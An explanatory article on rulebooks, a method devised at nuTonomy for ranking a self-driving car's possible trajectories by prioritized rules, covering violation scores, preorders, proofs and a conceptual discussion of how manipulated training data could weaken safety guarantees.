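# Rulebooks: ranking a self-driving car's possible trajectories by prioritized rules

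## The problem rulebooks were built to solve

A rulebook formally specifies how a self-driving car should behave. It consists of a finite set of driving rules, each with a way to score how badly a given drive breaks it, and a possibly incomplete ranking of the rules by importance. Engineers at nuTonomy, which later became part of the robotaxi developer Motional, devised the method for their own cars and published it in 2019.

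Rulebooks deal with conflicts between rules, which are common in city driving. Suppose a truck is double-parked on a street with a solid center line. A car behind it can wait until the driver finishes unloading, or it can cross the line and go round. Aptiv, the car-parts supplier that owned nuTonomy when the method came out, gives this example in its explainer *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, along with one of a car that has to stop at a green light because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the method, describes a harsher case in which a car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. If it stays in its lane, it hits the obstacle, and if it swerves, it avoids a collision but crosses a double solid line.

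Take a specification with two requirements, never hit anything and never cross a double line, which a drive meets only if it meets both. With a third, clumsier maneuver added for comparison, the verdicts are these:

| Trajectory | Hits the obstacle | Crosses the double line | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay in lane | yes | no | no |
| *b*: swerve in time | no | yes | no |
| *c*: swerve late and clip the obstacle | yes | yes | no |

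Almost any driver would choose *b*. But all three fail the specification, so a planner (the part of the software that chooses the car's path) has no basis for preferring *b*, even to *c*, which breaks both rules. If the planner accepts only paths that meet the specification, it finds none.

Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a formula requiring a car, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, to slow down until she reaches the sidewalk. In the logic's basic form, a drive either satisfies a formula or violates it. Some versions also measure the degree of satisfaction. For a speed limit, the measure might be the lowest value of the limit minus the car's speed during the drive,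 so a car that peaks at 2 km/h over the limit gets −2 and one that peaks at 20 km/h over gets −20.

Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule makes it possible to compare two speeding cars, but it doesn't settle whether speeding a little is worse than straying a little over the line. Censi and colleagues acknowledged that other formalisms, such as those based on fuzzy logic, could already measure how far a car satisfies each rule. They found that these formalisms lacked a precise hierarchy among the rules, and they set out to provide one.

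A rulebook keeps each rule simple and states the priorities separately. Without a hierarchy, the rules themselves would need exceptions, such as "never cross a double line, except to avoid a collision." That exception handles the case above, but it needs its own exception for oncoming traffic, and probably another for a cyclist alongside, so the rule about double lines gradually fills with conditions about other road users.

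Planning with prioritized rules predates the 2019 rulebooks paper. Research on minimum-violation planning, where a planner that can't satisfy every rule looks for the path that breaks them least, went back to at least 2013, and Emilio Frazzoli, one of the rulebooks paper's seven authors, had taken part in it. Those planners compared paths by the most important rule first and turned to the next rule only on a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. A rulebook gives exactly this comparison when its rules are ranked in a single order. The paper's main contribution is to let some priorities stay open. Such a rulebook can still rank many of the possible outcomes, and its writers can fill in the missing priorities later.

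### Ranking outcomes

The paper's other authors were Andrea Censi, Konstantin Slutsky, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Dmitry Yershov, Scott Pendleton and James Fu, all then at nuTonomy. They wanted a specification that was precise enough for a regulator to adopt but could include very different kinds of requirements. The sources of these requirements include traffic law, ethics, local custom and engineering limits, such as a cap on speed when the computers need more time to interpret the scene. One of their examples of local custom is the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green.

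Censi and colleagues specify only the car's actions and their results in the world, which an outside observer could measure, and not the software's internal states. A rulebook therefore ranks complete outcomes, which they call realizations. A realization is the trajectory of the car together with the trajectories of everyone around it. The others are included because the same swerve across a double line is harmless on an empty road and may be fatal with a van coming the other way. The car's path is the same in both cases, but the realizations are different, and the rules score them differently. When nothing depends on what the others do, it is simpler to speak of the car's trajectory alone.

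This choice makes a rulebook independent of the technology inside the car. One could apply the same rulebook to a hand-written planner, a neural network or a human driver, provided that someone recorded what happened. The drawback is that the planner can't determine during the drive which realization will come about, since that depends partly on other people.

The method also has no concept of infeasibility. In many planning methods a requirement such as "no collision" acts as a hard constraint: the planner discards any path that breaks it and picks the best of what remains. One of the paper's own experiments shows how this can fail. The authors led the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe, to believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead and were creeping toward it at 1 m/s. The car was traveling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². Its stopping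 distance was therefore

9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 meters,

which is already more than the gap, before one counts the approach of the other vehicles. Steering could change which vehicle the car hit, but no available path avoided both. A hard constraint would have eliminated every option at the moment when the choice among them mattered most. In a rulebook every realization stays in the comparison, however bad it is. In the authors' words, an agent in this position "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option."

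A rulebook therefore contains no outright prohibitions. A pedestrian's protection depends entirely on how the relevant rules measure harm and how high they rank. This shifts much of the responsibility for safety to whoever sets the priorities.

Censi and colleagues argued that national or global regulation should set the rules and priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate, and that manufacturers could decide the rest. Their maxim was "good specifications specify little", meaning that the shared rules and priorities should fix what society cares about and leave everything else open. In the workflow they describe, developers then resolve the remaining ambiguities until the rules form a total order, in which every rule ranks either above or below every other, and the planner uses that order.

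### Use at nuTonomy, and Motional since

nuTonomy began in 2013 as a spinoff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Delphi, the car-parts supplier that became Aptiv, bought it in 2017. According to Axios' *Hyundai and Aptiv name their self-driving company Motional* (2020), Aptiv and Hyundai formed a joint venture in March 2020, each with half, and Aptiv moved its self-driving technology and about 700 engineers into it. The venture took the name Motional that August. Motional lists the paper by Censi and colleagues among its publications, although it predates the company.

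Censi and colleagues said explicitly that nuTonomy used the method. In the abstract of a February talk with the same title as the paper, Censi (2019) also described it as an approach "which we use" on the company's cars. According to the paper, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. That code was for level 4 autonomy in a limited domain, meaning that the car drives itself without human help within certain areas and conditions. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ordered priority groups.

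Grouping the rules saves a great deal of work, because two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, too many to consider separately. If a dozen groups of roughly equal size are ranked, placing each rule in a group settles more than nine tenths of the pairs. The authors thought it beyond dispute only that human safety comes first, and considered every other priority among the groups open for discussion.

The company's own engineers reported the figure of 15, and the figure of 200 is their estimate for something they had not yet built. According to a footnote, the paper's examples illustrate the philosophy and are "not the precise specification we use". The paper also simplifies the scenarios and leaves out the extensive checking that safety-critical rules require. It is therefore good evidence that a rulebook of modest size ran on nuTonomy's cars around 2019, but much weaker evidence about what was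 in it.

The idea did not become an industry standard in the years that followed. Mehdipour and three colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on how, or how far, self-driving cars should follow prioritized specifications. Three of the four worked at Motional.

Motional has since changed its approach to planning, and it paused commercial service in 2024. In the post *Technical Speaking*, Hu (2025), one of the company's principal engineers, described a move from rule-based planning to machine learning, partly because rule-based systems grow brittle as they get bigger and their rules "conflict and interact in unforeseen ways". In the new planner, a neural network proposes a limited set of trajectories and a conventional optimizer adds more. A trained model then ranks them all for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving. This ranking does the job of a rulebook, but Hu doesn't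 mention rulebooks or explain how the model trades one objective against another.

In July 2025, Motional's chief executive, Major (2025), wrote in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that the company now combined large learned models with "tried and true safety backstops", but she did not specify the backstops. Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026) quotes her as describing a transition from "a more classic robotic solution" to one based on foundation models (large general-purpose networks). According to the brief passage on planning in Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), the system predicts what others will do and generates "safe and lawful vehicle paths", using models that the company develops and validates with driving data and simulation. On December 2, 2026, Broderick (2026)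 reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional was now carrying Uber customers with nobody at the wheel.

This system may still use a rulebook, perhaps in the backstops or in the tests that new software has to pass, or just as possibly it may not. The company's descriptions of its planner don't show which is true, and statements from 2019 don't show what the cars use in 2026.

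### Preorders

The mathematics of rulebooks rests on one notion, the preorder, which is a ranking that tolerates both ties and gaps. A small example with five rules is enough to introduce it. The arrows point from the less important rule to the more important one, which is how Censi and colleagues draw them (some later papers do the reverse):

gentle steering ⇄ gentle braking → lane keeping → no collision ← obstacle clearance

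Write *r* ≤ *s* for "rule *s* is at least as important as rule *r*". Whoever drew this graph stated five such relations, one for each arrowhead. A relation is a preorder if it has two properties:

- It is reflexive: *r* ≤ *r* for every rule *r*. Each rule is trivially as important as itself.
- It is transitive: if *r* ≤ *s* and *s* ≤ *t*, then *r* ≤ *t*. Priorities carry over along chains of arrows.

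Reflexivity adds five relations to the five in the drawing, and transitivity adds three more. Gentle braking is below lane keeping, which is below no collision, so gentle braking is also below no collision. Gentle steering is below gentle braking, so it is also below lane keeping and no collision. These 13 relations are all that follow from the graph.

The five rules form ten pairs. In six of them, one rule is strictly more important than the other, written *r* < *s*, which means that *r* ≤ *s* holds and *s* ≤ *r* does not. Gentle steering and gentle braking have equal rank because each is at least as important as the other. Obstacle clearance is incomparable with lane keeping, gentle braking and gentle steering, which means that neither rule in each pair is at least as important as the other.

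Neither equal rank nor incomparability gives one rule precedence over the other, but only equal rank means that two rules have the same relations to all other rules. Gentle steering has equal rank with gentle braking, so it also ranks below lane keeping, even without an arrow of its own. Incomparable rules have no ranking between them, not even an equal one, and two rules can each be incomparable with a third and still be ranked against each other. Obstacle clearance is incomparable with both lane keeping and gentle braking, yet lane keeping is strictly more important than gentle braking. Obstacle clearance therefore doesn't have equal rank with either of them.

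A preorder is total if it has no incomparable pairs. Placing obstacle clearance between lane keeping and no collision would make the example total. To get a total order, which ranks the rules in a single line, someone would also have to break the tie between the two comfort rules.

A rulebook involves two preorders. People write down the first, which ranks the rules. The second ranks realizations, the car's possible trajectories, and follows from the first together with the scores that the rules assign. It can also have gaps, so a rulebook may leave two trajectories unranked against each other. The two orders run in opposite directions, since a greater rule is more important but a smaller trajectory is better, because a smaller score means a lesser violation. For the car that could not stop in time, the rulebook places lane keeping < no collision, so *b* < *a*, which means the swerve across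 the double line is better than the crash.

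## How a rule scores a trajectory

A rule is a function *r* that gives every realization *x* a violation score *r*(*x*) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. Censi and colleagues set no further conditions on the function, writing that "[a]ny scalar function will do."

The people who write the rules must decide how bad each violation is. A speed limit defines speeding, for example, but not whether a long, slight excess is worse than a short, large one. Censi and colleagues assume that the car will sometimes have to break a rule to follow a more important one, so they advise rule writers to concentrate on what the car should do in those cases.

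When the outcomes are known, only the order of a rule's scores matters, so switching from meters to centimeters or squaring every score doesn't change how trajectories compare. Choosing a different quantity to measure can change the comparison.

As an example, Censi and colleagues consider three scores for a speed limit of 45 km/h. Suppose trajectory *a* stays at 50 km/h for 20 seconds, trajectory *b* overtakes at 75 km/h for 4 seconds, and both otherwise keep to the limit.

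| Score | *a*: 50 km/h for 20 s | *b*: 75 km/h for 4 s | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any speeding, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Seconds above the limit | 20 | 4 | *b* |
| Seconds above the limit × largest excess in km/h | 20 × 5 = 100 | 4 × 30 = 120 | *a* |

The yes/no score is the least useful because it gives the car no reason to speed less once it has to speed at all. The other two scores do give it one, but they rank the trajectories differently.

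Multiplying the time spent speeding by the largest excess counts a brief peak as if it had lasted the whole time. A car that drives at 46 km/h for 19 seconds and at 75 km/h for one second scores 20 × 30 = 600, five times as much as *b*, which spends four seconds at 75. Adding up the excess second by second gives a more sensible 49 for this car and 120 for *b*. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, work done largely at Motional, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) similarly use the excess at each moment, but they square it, average it over the trajectory and take the square root. Squaring gives large excesses more weight, but averaging makes the same burst of speeding count for less in a longer drive.

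### Collisions and clearance

Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The car will then avoid a collision if it can, and otherwise slow down as much as possible before impact.

An example from Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, shows the effect of braking. Wongpiromsarn, one of the authors of the 2019 paper, uses the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the car's kinetic energy. A car is traveling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian enters the road 25 meters ahead. If it doesn't brake, the score is 15² = 225. If it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the score falls to

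15² − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175,

which corresponds to an impact at about 13.2 m/s. Braking at 4.5 m/s² brings the car to a stop just in time, for a score of zero. A yes/no rule would treat the first two outcomes as equally bad.

The formula uses energy as a proxy for injury, so a collision that splits the same energy between two pedestrians gets the same total as one that delivers it all to one person. It also doesn't account for children being more easily injured. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, uses a different formula, which adds the kinetic energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian or cyclist gains.

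Clearance rules deal with the space that the car leaves around others. For passing a stationary vehicle, Censi and colleagues use

max(0, required distance − actual distance),

where the actual distance is the smallest sideways gap during the pass. If the required distance is 1.5 meters, a gap of 0.9 meters scores 0.6, and gaps of 1.5 and 3 meters both score zero. Once the car has left enough room, the rule expresses no preference for more, which gives less important rules a chance to decide.

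The required distance can also depend on speed. In the pedestrian rule of Xiao and colleagues, it is a fixed distance plus an amount proportional to the car's speed. If the fixed distance were 1 meter and the added amount 0.1 meters for each m/s, a car would need 1.5 meters at 5 m/s and 2.5 meters at 15 m/s. A car passing 2 meters from a pedestrian would therefore comply at 5 m/s but be half a meter short at 15 m/s.

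### The worst moment or the total

Many rules apply throughout a drive, so the formula has to turn a series of momentary violations into one number. Chang and colleagues score clearance from other vehicles by the worst moment, and they also consider adding up the violations over time. Suppose that the required distance is again 1.5 meters and that the software measures the gap once a second:

| Trajectory | Gaps that are too small | Worst shortfall | Sum of shortfalls |
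|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.9 m, once | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *q* | 1.3 m, five times | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Trajectory *q* ranks higher by the worst-moment score and *p* by the sum. Chang and colleagues tried substitutions of this kind on trajectories that people had judged, and some of the rulebook's preferences also changed.

Both methods can encourage bad driving. Under the worst-moment score, a car that has once come within 0.9 meters can stay that close for the rest of the drive without increasing its score. Under the sum, a car squeezing past a row of parked vehicles can halve its score by going twice as fast, because it then spends half as long too close to them. Requiring more distance at higher speeds partly corrects this.

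Xiao and colleagues choose for each rule whether to score a trajectory by its worst moment or by its average over time. They use the worst moment for clearance from pedestrians and parked vehicles, and the average for speed limits, lane keeping and clearance from moving vehicles. Using the worst moment makes sense for pedestrians, since one very close pass can frighten or injure someone however considerate the rest of the drive was. When a rule involves several road users, the formula then combines their scores into one.

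### When a score stops growing

A formula can work well for small violations and fail for large ones. Chang and colleagues found such a flaw in a natural score for staying within the drivable area, namely the area of the car's footprint that lies outside it. This score rises as the car leaves the road, but stops rising once the whole car is off. From then on, the rule no longer distinguishes between a car that comes to rest just beyond the edge and one that carries on across a field. Their repair adds the square of the distance between the car and the drivable area, and the rule takes the largest value of the sum during the drive:

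score = max over time of (area outside + distance²).

For a car measuring 4.5 by 2 meters, with a footprint of 9 square meters, the two versions compare as follows:

| Farthest position of the car | Area outside | Distance from the road | Area-only score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half off the road | 4.5 m² | 0 m | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Just wholly off | 9 m² | 0 m | 9 | 9 |
| 3 m beyond the edge | 9 m² | 3 m | 9 | 18 |
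| 10 m beyond the edge | 9 m² | 10 m | 9 | 109 |

The distance is zero while any part of the car is still on the road, so the new term affects the score only once the whole car has left the road. The old score stopped changing at that point, but with the new term, a trajectory scores better if the car stops early or turns back.

### Comfort, progress and temporal logic

Rules can cover comfort, efficiency and passengers' preferences as well as laws and duties, and Wongpiromsarn includes all three. One of Wongpiromsarn's comfort rules squares the amount by which braking exceeds a comfortable level, so braking at 4.5 m/s² when 1 m/s² is comfortable scores 3.5² = 12.25. Censi and colleagues have a rule whose score is the length of the path. Every car that moves scores above zero on it, but the rule still works because a rulebook only has to rank paths from shorter to longer.

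To score progress, Chang and colleagues reuse the expression from their drivable-area rule, but they replace the road with the destination and take the smallest value during the drive instead of the largest. A car that is entirely inside the destination area at any moment scores zero, and a car that never arrives gets a score for its closest approach.

The two rules correspond to "always" and "eventually" in temporal logic. In versions of the logic that measure the degree of satisfaction, "always" takes the value at the worst moment and "eventually" takes the value at the best. Violations have negative values, so one can turn such a formula into a rule by reversing the sign and replacing any negative result with zero. For "always stay at or below 45 km/h", trajectory *a* then scores 5 and trajectory *b* scores 30, regardless of how long each one speeds.

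Rule writers can use the logical formula to test compliance and choose a different score for violations. Chang and colleagues do this for driving on the wrong side of the road. Their formula requires the car never to be on that side, and their score adds up how much of the car is over the line at each moment. According to Wongpiromsarn, this freedom distinguishes rulebooks from most methods based on temporal logic, which measure every requirement in the same way.

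### Learned rules and adversarial data

A score can also come from data. Censi and colleagues mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behavior what the driver was trying to achieve, and more generally any technique that measures deviation from a model. Engineers can also write the formula and use data only to set a number in it, such as the required clearance, so that the car adapts to local habits.

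Scoring a trajectory against human driving can count differences as errors. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner with a replay of the human driver in 150 recorded traffic scenes. On 16 safety and traffic rules that made no reference to the recording, the planner's compliance was on average only 0.04 percentage points lower than the replay's. On two rules that measured closeness to the recorded drive, it was 10.1 points lower. The replay has an advantage on those two rules because it repeats the recorded drive, so most of the planner's apparent deficit came from driving differently. However, the planner's compliance was two to three points lower on three of the 16 rules, including the speed limit.

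Censi and colleagues write that, with the safety rules at the top of the hierarchy, the system can adapt through learning "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data", meaning data manipulated to mislead it. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If *x* scores worse than *y* on a safety rule, only an advantage on a more important rule can make up for that. A learned rule ranked below every safety rule can never supply such an advantage, whatever scores it gives.

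A system that learns all its trade-offs from data has no such protection. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) trained several models on people's choices between pairs of simulated drives, and nobody had tampered with the data. In one pair, two models (a logistic regression and a random forest) still preferred hitting a pedestrian to hitting a vehicle, although 29 of the 34 people who judged the pair chose the opposite. A rulebook that the company's experts wrote by hand chose correctly, because its most important rule was to avoid collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

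However, the guarantee covers only what the safety rules measure, and Censi and colleagues propose to learn the required clearance from data. Suppose an attacker manipulates the data and reduces that clearance from 1.5 meters to 10 centimeters. A car that passes a parked van with 20 centimeters to spare then complies with both the clearance rule and the collision rule, but its passengers have lost their safety margin if the van's door opens. If clearance counts as a safety rule, the attacker has changed a safety rule directly, so its high rank doesn't protect the passengers.

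The 2019 paper's illustration of rule groups for a robotaxi avoids this problem, because the top rules would be written by hand and only some of those near the bottom would be learned. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011), which Censi and colleagues cite as using a similar principle, makes the same separation. Its controller learns one model of the system to improve performance and checks safety against another model with fixed bounds on its error. Later work on rulebooks has been less strict. Helou and colleagues concluded from their data that one pedestrian-clearance threshold might be too demanding and that another should rise faster with speed. Chang and colleagues adjust the numbers in their rules to match human preferences, starting with the most important rules that contain numbers. Either approach may improve a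 rule when the data are sound, but it also lets manipulated data change rules that are supposed to be protected from it.

Even a correct safety rule needs accurate information about the road to score a trajectory correctly. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack in which poisoned training data can make a driving model wrongly predict that the road ahead is clear. A collision rule would then give a perfect score to a trajectory that runs someone over, and changing the order of the rules could not correct that score.

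Finally, the planner has to apply the priorities exactly. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner penalizes violations of more important rules more heavily and minimizes the total penalty. They acknowledge that a large enough gain on a minor rule can therefore outweigh a safety violation. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and a learned rule has a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.1 adds 100 to the total. An attacker who can make the learned rule penalize the safe trajectory by 101 more than the unsafe one can then make the planner choose the unsafe one.

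Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, learn weights for the parts of a temporal logic safety formula. The weights are always positive, so they can't turn a violation into compliance, and the system never ranks an unsafe behavior above a safe one. But when every available behavior is unsafe, the learned weights can change which one ranks highest. Fixed safety rules at the top of a rulebook still rank the options in that case.

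## How prioritized rules rank trajectories

A rulebook ranks two trajectories by comparing their scores rule by rule, with the more important rules prevailing. Censi and colleagues define the comparison as follows. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y*, in symbols *x* ≲ *y*, if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *s* > *r* with *s*(*x*) < *s*(*y*).

In words, for every rule on which *x* scores worse than *y*, *x* must score better on some strictly more important rule. If *x* is no worse on any rule, the condition holds. One better score can offset any number of worse scores on less important rules, however much worse they are. A better score on a rule of equal or incomparable rank does not offset a worse one.

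Asking the question in both directions gives one of four verdicts:

| *x* ≲ *y*? | *y* ≲ *x*? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | *x* is strictly better (*x* < *y*) |
| no | yes | *y* is strictly better (*y* < *x*) |
| yes | yes | tie |
| no | no | incomparable |

Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, turn the definition into a procedure. Their version allows for a tolerance, and with the tolerance set to zero it tests exactly whether *x* ≲ *y*:

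1. Put rules of equal rank into one group, and list the groups so that more important ones come before less important ones.
2. Take the next group on the list. If *x* scores worse than *y* on any rule in it, stop: *x* is not at least as good as *y*.
3. Otherwise, if *x* scores better on at least one rule in the group, strike every less important group from the list.
4. Go back to step 2. If the list runs out, *x* ≲ *y*.

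Step 3 can safely remove groups because the better score already outweighs any worse score in them. Stopping in step 2 is correct because step 3 would already have removed the group if *x* had a better score on a more important rule.

Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues give a small example with one rule at the top and two incomparable rules below it. Trajectory *u* scores (1, 3, 4) on the three rules, *v* scores (2, 3, 4) and *w* scores (2, 4, 1), where lower scores are better. Trajectory *u* beats *w* on the top rule, so both other rules drop off the list and *u* is strictly better, even though it does much worse on the third rule. Trajectory *v* scores one point worse than *u* on the top rule and the same on the others. It therefore ties with *w* on the top rule, and the other two rules stay on the list. Because *v* is better than *w* on the second rule and worse on the third, the two are incomparable.

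### An obstacle in the lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. On *a*, the obstacle blocks the car. On *b*, the car stays in its lane but passes too close to the obstacle. On *c* and *d*, it leaves enough room by crossing the lane boundary, and *d* is longer than *c*.

The rulebook has four rules. The blockage, clearance and lane-keeping rules each give a score of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the fourth rule's score is the length of the path. Blockage is the most important rule and path length the least important. Clearance and lane keeping lie between them and are incomparable:

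path length < clearance < blockage

path length < lane keeping < blockage

| Trajectory | Blockage | Clearance | Lane keeping | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stuck behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| *b*: past it inside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| *c*: past it across the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | second longest |
| *d*: the same, by a longer path | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

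Four trajectories make six pairs:

| Pair | Rules that favor the first | Rules that favor the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | path length | blockage | *b* < *a* |
| *a*, *c* | lane keeping, path length | blockage, clearance | *c* < *a* |
| *a*, *d* | lane keeping, path length | blockage, clearance | *d* < *a* |
| *b*, *c* | lane keeping, path length | clearance | incomparable |
| *b*, *d* | lane keeping, path length | clearance | incomparable |
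| *c*, *d* | path length | none | *c* < *d* |

Trajectory *a* ranks last because it is the only one that violates the most important rule. Trajectories *c* and *d* differ only in path length, so the least important rule determines their order.

Trajectories *b* and *c* are incomparable. Trajectory *b* is worse on clearance, and the two tie on blockage, the only rule more important than clearance. Trajectory *c* is worse on lane keeping and path length. Its better clearance offsets the longer path but not the lane violation, because clearance doesn't rank above lane keeping. The same reasoning applies to *b* and *d*.

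The complete ranking is therefore *b* < *a* and *c* < *d* < *a*, with *b* incomparable to both *c* and *d*. A trajectory is optimal if no available trajectory is strictly better, so *b* and *c* are both optimal. Trajectory *d* is incomparable to the optimal *b* but is not optimal itself, because *c* is better. If *c* were impossible, *d* would also be optimal.

A planner that follows this rulebook may choose either *b* or *c* until someone ranks clearance against lane keeping. Censi and colleagues call this an important feature because it leaves the implementation free to choose the details "that we do not care about". But most people would care whether a car brushes past an obstacle or enters the next lane. The gap in the ranking may only mean that nobody has decided yet, and a rulebook represents that indecision in the same way as indifference.

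The yes/no scores also make the ranking look tidier than it would be in practice. Censi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that real scores would be continuous. Suppose the required clearance is 1.5 meters, and a car that stays just inside its lane passes the obstacle with 1 meter to spare. Each centimeter the car moves over the line reduces the clearance violation by a centimeter and increases the lane violation by the same amount. Every position between 0 and 50 centimeters over the line is incomparable with every other, so all of them are optimal. Moving beyond 50 centimeters only increases the lane violation, so those positions are strictly worse than the one at 50. The rulebook narrows the choice to a range, and path length has no influence within it.

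### Why the ranking is consistent

The relation ≲ is useful only if it is a preorder. It is reflexive because no trajectory scores worse than itself. Transitivity is less obvious, because the rule that makes up for *x* scoring worse than *y* on another rule may be one on which *y* scores worse than *z*.

Suppose that *x* ≲ *y* and *y* ≲ *z*, and let *r* be any rule on which *x* scores worse than *z*. To show that *x* ≲ *z*, one has to find a more important rule on which *x* scores better than *z*. The proof by Censi and colleagues climbs through the rulebook to find it:

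1. Since *x* is worse than *z* on *r*, either *x* is worse than *y* on *r*, or *y* is worse than *z* on *r*. In either case, the assumptions supply a more important rule *r*₁ on which *x* is better than *y*, or *y* is better than *z*. Take the case in which *x* is better than *y* on *r*₁. The other case works in the same way.
2. If *y* is no worse than *z* on *r*₁, then *x* is better than *z* on *r*₁, and the search is over.
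3. If *y* is worse than *z* on *r*₁, then *y* ≲ *z* supplies a still more important rule *r*₂ on which *y* is better than *z*. If *x* is no worse than *y* on *r*₂, the search is over. If it is worse, *x* ≲ *y* supplies a rule *r*₃ above *r*₂, and so on.

This builds a chain *r* < *r*₁ < *r*₂ < … in which every rule is strictly more important than all the rules before it, so no rule appears twice. A rulebook has finitely many rules, so the chain must stop. It can stop only at a rule on which *x* is better than *z*, as required.

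Finiteness is essential to this argument. Imagine an endless ladder of rules, each more important than the one below, with these scores:

| Rule | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least important) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 6, … | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 7, … | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Trajectory *x* is worse than *y* on every odd-numbered rule but better on the even-numbered rule just above it, so *x* ≲ *y*. Likewise, *y* is worse than *z* on every even-numbered rule but better on the odd-numbered rule just above it, so *y* ≲ *z*. Yet *x* is worse than *z* on rule 1 and better on none, so *x* ≲ *z* is false. The chain in the proof would continue up through these rules without end.

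Transitivity excludes preference cycles. Suppose that *x* < *y*, *y* < *z* and *z* < *x*. The first two relations give *x* ≲ *z*, but *z* < *x* requires that *x* ≲ *z* be false. The same argument rules out longer cycles. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, points out that this makes optimality well defined. In a cycle of three trajectories, another would always be better, so a planner choosing among only those three would have no optimal one.

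With a finite list of candidates, an optimal trajectory always exists. A planner can start with any candidate and keep switching to a strictly better one, and because the ranking has no cycles, it eventually reaches one that nothing beats. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no optimal one. Suppose the most important rule forbids touching a stop line, with a score of 1 for touching it and 0 otherwise, and a lesser rule scores the distance between the car and the line. Stopping 10 centimeters short is better than stopping 20 short, and however close the car stops, it could have stopped closer. Stopping exactly on the line is worse than any of these because it breaks the more important rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that an optimum exists when the set of options is closed and bounded and the scores vary continuously. In this example, the score for touching the line isn't continuous because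 it jumps from 0 to 1.

The ranking achieves this consistency by counting every difference on a more important rule, however small. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues give an example in which one option scores 1 on the more important rule and a million on the lesser one, while the other scores 1.001 and 1. In the exact order, the option with the million wins. An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, but that can create cycles. Suppose that clearance matters more than travel time and that differences in clearance below 10 centimeters don't count:

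| Trajectory | Clearance violation | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 cm | 30 s |
| *y* | 8 cm | 20 s |
| *z* | 16 cm | 10 s |

Now *y* beats *x* on time, and *z* beats *y* on time, but *x* beats *z* on clearance because a 16-centimeter difference is too large to ignore. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues considered a definition in which an improvement had to exceed a tolerance before it could offset anything. They rejected it because it breaks a form of transitivity that their search algorithm relies on. Rounding every clearance score to the nearest 10 centimeters before comparing trajectories avoids this problem, because a rounded score is just another rule and the proof still applies.

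### When two trajectories tie

Two trajectories tie if each is at least as good as the other. Censi and colleagues use the chain argument to prove that this happens only when both have the same score on every rule, but there is a shorter proof.

Suppose that *x* and *y* score differently on at least one rule. There are finitely many such rules, so we can choose one, *t*, for which *x* and *y* score equally on every more important rule. The trajectory that scores worse on *t* would need a better score on a more important rule to be at least as good as the other. It has no such score, so the two trajectories don't tie.

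As a result, priorities alone cannot make violations of two different rules equally bad. A rule writer may consider being 10 centimeters over the line exactly as bad as passing 10 centimeters too close. Ranking one of the lane and clearance rules above the other makes one violation worse, and leaving them unranked or giving them equal rank makes the two trajectories incomparable. To treat the violations as equally bad, the writer has to merge the two rules into one.

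The short proof also suggests a quick way to compare two trajectories by hand. The first step is to cross out every rule that scores them equally, and the second is to cross out every rule that ranks below another remaining rule. If no rules are left, the trajectories tie. If every remaining rule gives the same trajectory the better score, that trajectory is strictly better. Otherwise, the two are incomparable. For *b* and *c* in the obstacle example, this removes blockage, where the scores are equal, and path length, which ranks below clearance and lane keeping. Of those two remaining rules, one gives *b* the better score and the other gives *c* the better score, so the trajectories are incomparable.

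### Total orders, equal rank and incomparability

When the rules form a total order, the most important rule on which two trajectories differ determines by itself which one ranks higher. The ranking is therefore lexicographic, as in older work on minimum-violation planning. Any two trajectories are comparable, and they tie only if their scores are equal on every rule.

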